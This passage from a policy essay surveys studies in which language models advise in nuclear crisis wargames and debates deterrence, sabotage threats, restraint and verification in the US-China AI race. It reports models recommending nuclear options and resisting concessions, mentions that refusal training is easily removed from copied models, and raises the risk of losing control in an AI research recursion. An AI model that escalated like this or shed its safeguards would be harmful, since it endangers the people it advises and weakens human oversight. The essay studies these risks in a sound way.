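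Pressure can instead make some models choose nuclear options more often. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models did not change significantly.

Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect. Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31 percent when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This could reflect a bias or real differences in strategy. In a quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, models advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

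Payne made one leader cautious and the other a risk-taker, and made one side the aggressor in every game. But each model played in much the same style whichever side it was on. The aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, about what chance would produce.

None of these studies directly tests whether a government could set a model to seek gains or stability. To test this, a researcher would have to give the same model the same crisis, tell it in some runs to change the status quo and in others to preserve it, and record what it gained and how often war broke out. With enough runs, the results would show how much extra risk of war came with each gain, at least for that model in that game.

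### Commanders and advisers

Language models learn from text, and writers have produced far more about the Cuban missile crisis than about disputes that officials settled quietly. Payne notes that his models' training texts probably include Cold War books that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the Brookings Institution, warns that an AI that had learned from the doctrines and imaginary scenarios of the Cold War might have advised leaders to act on the mistaken beliefs of the time.

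Payne answers that his three models behaved very differently in the same Cold War setting, so the setting alone didn't determine what they did. They could still share a bias, such as their refusal to make concessions. But a bias toward escalation is a problem for anyone deciding whether to take a model's advice, whatever the cause of the bias.

No nuclear state has said it will let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine have promised in some form to keep people in control. Games in which a model plays the president are therefore unrealistic. Payne accepts this, as do Jensen and colleagues, but they reply that models may still help prepare the assessments and options that leaders see. For example, a staff officer might ask a model for possible responses to a Russian troop movement. If the model includes a nuclear threat in only some runs, whether the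 president sees that option could depend on which run the officer used.

An adviser's effect also depends on the people who receive the advice. They may ignore an extreme suggestion, or they may see the next most extreme one as moderate by comparison. Neither the tournament nor the benchmark included human decision-makers. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have disagreed with one another just as much.

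The models in these studies range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and none of the studies shows how the models of autumn 2026 would behave. Newer models may be more careful, or they may be better at winning games that reward escalation. We can't tell which by comparing the 2024 games with the 2026 ones, because the rules differed as well as the models.

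## Deterrence, restraint and state practice in the competition over AI

The players in the crisis games used AI while fighting over islands, allies or borders, but states may also fight over AI itself. A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead has to decide whether to catch up, make a deal or try to stop the rival.

### Why a lead could invite attack

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if the United States built AI that outperforms people at most mental work well before anyone else did. The United States might use this AI to design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or manipulate politics abroad. At the extreme, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way on every important issue indefinitely.

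A rival that expects this has a reason to attack before the lead matures, as the declining state had in the earlier example of preventive war. Patell and Guest say it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the United States would also have to escape nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks AI won't let it do that. But a rival that wrongly expected such an advantage might attack anyway.

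The rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would then threaten the rival's survival, which Patell and Guest call trampling. Suppose the rival thinks each of these is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it. The chance of being trampled is then about 34 percent. If the rival would lose 100 by being trampled and 30 in a war that stopped the American project, it will attack once that chance exceeds 30 percent. Modest reassurance could prevent the war, since lowering only the last estimate to 60 percent reduces the chance of being trampled to about 29 percent.

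An attack that might fail is less tempting. If war had an even chance of stopping the project, the rival would attack only if it put the chance of being trampled above 60 percent. But the rival might lose much less through sabotage than through war. A cyberattack that meant a loss of 5 for the rival, and also had an even chance of working, would be worthwhile if the rival put the chance of being trampled above 10 percent.

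Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets of an attack, including data centers, chip factories, power lines, the AI models themselves and the people who build them. He adds that the leading state might also attack, to keep its monopoly. But he warns against assuming that China wants to stop American progress. Its leaders may be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then put it to better use, in which case they would rather steal American research than destroy it.

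### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this temptation into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to disable any AI project that seemed about to give a rival overwhelming power. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes the means as cyberattacks on foreign data centers or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

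Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think the threat is practical because advanced AI needs data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. They also point to lax security at most AI companies and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. A state could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money it needs to stay competitive.

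The proposal would tie the threat of sabotage mainly to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A state that did this might leap far ahead of everyone else or lose control of what it had built, which would alarm even its allies. The proposal also includes escalating levels of sabotage, talks between states about where the limits lie, and inspections. States would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as an escalation.

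Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still change how a state develops AI. Suppose a recursion is worth 10 but brings an 80 percent chance of sabotage, while a slower method is worth 5 and brings a 10 percent chance. If sabotage leaves the state with nothing, the recursion is worth 2 on average and the slower method 4.5, so the state chooses the slower method.

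The threat of sabotage gives the state a reason to be careful only if the rival can tell which method the state is using. If it can't, and the chance of sabotage is 45 percent either way, the recursion is worth 5.5 to the state and the slower method 2.75, so the state has no reason to choose the slower method.

Several critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal in its current form falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond.

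Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat works, since perhaps nobody has wanted to take down the grid. The comparison is also poor, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a rival would have to work out what was happening inside a data center.

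Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) isn't credible. Each country would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland, which would require nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would therefore watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, on what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger". He adds that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on striking first to enforce its limits.

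Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their system differs from nuclear deterrence because it works by preemption rather than retaliation. They therefore think critics are wrong to demand that a victim be able to identify its attacker and strike back. That is a fair answer to those critics, but it doesn't address Mazarr's objection that preemption rewards whoever acts early.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. If states already think this way, agreed limits and inspections could make them less likely to attack by mistake. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defense, which would mean a government loses less by carrying it out. In the earlier example, if the rival lost 2 instead of 5 by carrying out a cyberattack, it would do so whenever it put the chance of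 being trampled above 4 percent instead of 10, and a single misleading intelligence report could be enough to raise its estimate that far.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three groups. A state can protect its AI projects so that attacks fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure and reward rivals so that they are happier leaving things as they are.

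A state pays for most protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Protection also depends on attacks requiring resources or carrying risk, because a rival that can attack with little of either may keep trying even if it will probably fail. A country that already has a powerful military can spend less on making threats, but threats work poorly against an attacker that expects to stay hidden. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter, because a state that is losing the race might gladly see both sides' AI projects wrecked.

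Reassurance might include developing AI jointly, being more open, or leaving one's projects exposed to attack. Mueller illustrates why it matters with Japan in 1941, whose leaders launched a disastrous war because they were desperate about where peace was taking them. He warns that reassurance works slowly, because rivals believe actions over words and notice whatever fits their existing suspicions.

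Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium, which combines reassurance with protection, as an alternative to MAIM's threats and deliberate exposure. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would use new AI capabilities with restraint so that others did not fear subjugation. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The main part of the plan is resilience, which means dispersing and defending AI facilities, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing society to keep functioning through a disaster.

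He thinks this would be enough because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate. He worries more about a growing series of smaller dangers that attacks on a rival's data centers would not prevent, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own.

If Mazarr is right about the pace of AI progress, the United States gives up very little influence under his plan, because it keeps its AI industry and loses mainly an option to attack that he thinks it could not use anyway. If he is wrong and one side suddenly pulls ahead, a promise not to attack would come under great strain, and he admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. Belief in a sudden leap could be dangerous even if none occurs, though he reports that Chinese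 experts, by most accounts, do not see one approaching.

The two proposals give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Mazarr argues that a state that disperses and hides its AI facilities removes a rival's reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its facilities while refusing to negotiate confirms that it is belligerent. Their disagreement is another instance of the security dilemma. Mueller leans toward Mazarr's view, because most measures that protect an AI system add little to a state's ability to attack. That is true of a concrete wall, but hiding a data center also keeps rivals from learning what it is for. If both countries hide their facilities, as Mazarr advises, they will find it harder to learn about each other's, which he also advises.

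Mueller recommends some steps that avoid this problem. A state that can identify who carried out a covert attack deters attackers and threatens nobody else. The state leading the AI race can also avoid exaggerating what AI will do for its military. But he notes that American companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because it attracts investment, and that they shape opinion more than the government does.

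### How a leading state could show restraint

In the earlier example based on Kydd's work, a peaceful state could prove itself by giving up a weapon that an aggressive state would keep. Patell and Guest show why this may fail when a state could gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a leading state would lose 3 in a preventive war, and its rival will attack unless the leading state first makes some sacrifice to show restraint. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive state that expects to gain 20 from dominating its rival would accept a loss of up to 23, because avoiding war also protects its chance to dominate. An aggressive state would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival can't use the sacrifice to tell them apart.

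If the leading state faced a penalty of 20 or more for breaking its promise and trampling its rival, even an aggressive government would gain nothing by doing so. The rival then doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces, and a restrained state never incurs the penalty.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments might have no way to punish a state that had grown much more powerful than they were, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country enriched by AI. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may corrupt the old ones. A record of restraint made China's promise more believable in the survey experiment, but it would be less convincing here because no state has ever held so much power.

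Patell and Guest suggest three mechanisms that might create a large enough penalty or make an attack impossible:

- **Escrow:** The United States would place something valuable under another party's control and lose it by breaking its promise. It could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after an American attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time.
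- **Active shields:** The United States would build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up a large part of its arsenal, and nobody could be able to fool their sensors. A weapon that shuts down when it enters a rival's territory would be easier to build, because it only has to know where it is.
- **Automatic degradation:** If sensors detected an American first strike, the system would shut down key American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a serious complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

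An enemy might fake the evidence of a first strike and trigger the shutdown just before attacking. A government that built such a system would accept some risk of war to lower another. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States seems very unlikely to agree to any of these today, and that it is far from obvious that the country should.

In the nearer term, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. It could also appoint officials known for restraint and give Congress more control over the use of force. New laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so it might not have applied to a fast attack by machines. Even sensible reforms could backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such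 weapons were close.

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. These measures probably won't fully reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more promising when the rival doubts either point, as in the example where a fall from 70 to 60 percent prevented a war. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so the restraint might only have to last until then.

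| Proposal | War risk it accepts | Influence a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Sabotage could escalate, perhaps after a misjudgment of a rival's project | Any chance of a decisive lead |
| Restraint with resilience (Mazarr) | A rival may still attack if one side suddenly pulls ahead | The option to attack a rival's AI projects |
| Near-term restraint (Patell and Guest) | A rival may not believe it | Some freedom to use force quickly or secretly |
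| Escrow, shields and automatic shutdowns (Patell and Guest) | A false alarm or trick could disable defenses | The ability to strike first, and full control of some chips or weapons |

In theory, a restrained leader would give up only the power to threaten other states' survival and would keep all its other influence. In practice, that power is hard to separate from the rest. For example, an AI system that refuses to help with anything that could lead to a dangerous weapon would also refuse to help with a lot of useful research. Patell and Guest raise another difficulty for future work: a state able to bind itself may face demands for further promises that it should not make.

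### Whether speed or delay is more dangerous

All these plans have to work while AI is still improving. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, both writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about how fast it should improve. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before mature AGI, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are and assume the worst. She would shorten that period, provided that governments can roughly track everyone's progress using published test results and the amount of computing power in use.

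Brundage thinks racing makes companies and governments take shortcuts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. He also fears that hotlines would be too slow for a war between automated systems, and that fast progress in AI would leave a frightened government only weeks to decide whether to attack.

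Suppose the uncertain period would last 20 years, with a 2 percent chance of war each year. The total risk of war would be about 33 percent. If racing cut the period to 10 years without raising the yearly risk, the total would fall to 18 percent. If it also raised the yearly risk to 5 percent, the total would rise to 40 percent. In this example, Kreps is right as long as racing less than doubles the yearly risk.

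Some of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, a long period that going faster could shorten. Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, so there would be little to gain by going faster. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a race discourages. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. Going faster without openness would combine the dangers Kreps and Brundage each describe, so a government that wants to follow Kreps's advice has to secure openness first.

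### Checking what a rival is building

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued earlier that inspections that would reassure a rival about AI could also expose secrets that help the rival compete. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they call this the "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone because inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft. Inspectors of a general AI model, however, might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the military uses it.

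The history of rockets gives some support to the hope that states could make military AI look different from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel to carry heavier loads. This shows that policy can separate military from civilian technology, but the militaries used silos for their own reasons, not to help inspectors. With AI, they may save time and money by using the civilian version.

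A rival also has to know there are no secret systems. Patell and Guest note that this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Checks on known systems can also become outdated, because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Brundage thinks inspectors could start with the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centers use a lot of power and are hard to hide. But knowing where the chips are doesn't show how they are being used, and better AI methods let a state do more with fewer chips. Suppose a secret project needs 10 percent of a country's advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent. The missing 5 percent would be too few for the project, but if better methods halve the number it needs, the same inspections can no longer rule it out.

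Hardware guarantees are mechanisms attached to AI chips that would enforce limits on how the chips are used, or confirm that a system had stayed within agreed limits without revealing anything else about it. They could partly solve the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because a rival would learn only whether the state had complied. But according to Patell and Guest, the more flexible versions might take several years to develop. Hardware guarantees also couldn't stop permitted AI research from leading to a new weapon that doesn't need AI.

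Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI has choke points that would let one country control it, and point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American limits on chip exports. Brundage considers the chip supply a valuable choke point. Both could be right, since tracking a rival's chips is easier than keeping the rival from getting enough of them. But export limits also give China a reason to make its own chips, and Brundage warns that a separate Chinese supply chain would complicate tracking.

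### What governments have done so far

In November 2024, as Brundage notes, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Such a promise does little to reassure a rival, because a state with secure nuclear forces gives up almost nothing by making it, and compliance is hard to check. It can still be useful if both governments already wanted human control, because it gives officials on each side a common rule to plan around.

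In September 2026, after President Trump hosted Xi at the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would occur in November. Both said its purpose was to discuss risks and benefits, and neither quoted text mentions limits on what either country may build.

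A warning channel could help after an accident like the one in the Hoover Institution's game, where a malfunctioning Chinese system fired on an American ship. Setting up the channel requires almost no sacrifice from either side, so announcing it is weak evidence of their intentions. Using it would be stronger evidence, because a government that reported a serious failure its rival had not noticed would be revealing a weakness, and a government preparing to exploit its lead would be less willing to do that.

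Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which is narrower than the agreement he described because it covers only major actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

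According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the leaders' meeting included their agreement. A promise to keep people involved in all military decisions could require large sacrifices, particularly from China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents, but warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An unwritten promise that doesn't specify which decisions it covers leaves both militaries free to rely on AI in this way.

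American export controls don't reassure China, even though American companies lose sales, because the controls are meant to preserve the American lead. A government that planned to use its lead against China would have even more reason to accept the lost sales. The United States has also let Nvidia sell China some chips, such as the H200, under license. These sales give up a little of the lead, and in principle they could show that Washington isn't seeking a monopoly. But they also earn money, so a government with no interest in reassuring China might allow them too. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

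American statements about the pace of development point the other way. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it". In September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A Chinese official could take this as a sign that Washington will not slow down to reassure anyone. In the example of the three estimates, this would raise the second, the chance that the United States gets a decisive advantage, but it doesn't show that the United States would use its lead to subjugate China.

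The plan for sharing information could eventually require both countries to give up more. In Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. General advice about testing reveals little, but sharing actual results would show what a country's models can do and where they fail. That would give each government some of the openness that Kreps thinks a safe race needs. Bessent expected the meeting to advance the dialogue, but it is unclear whether the separate exchange due by November took place.
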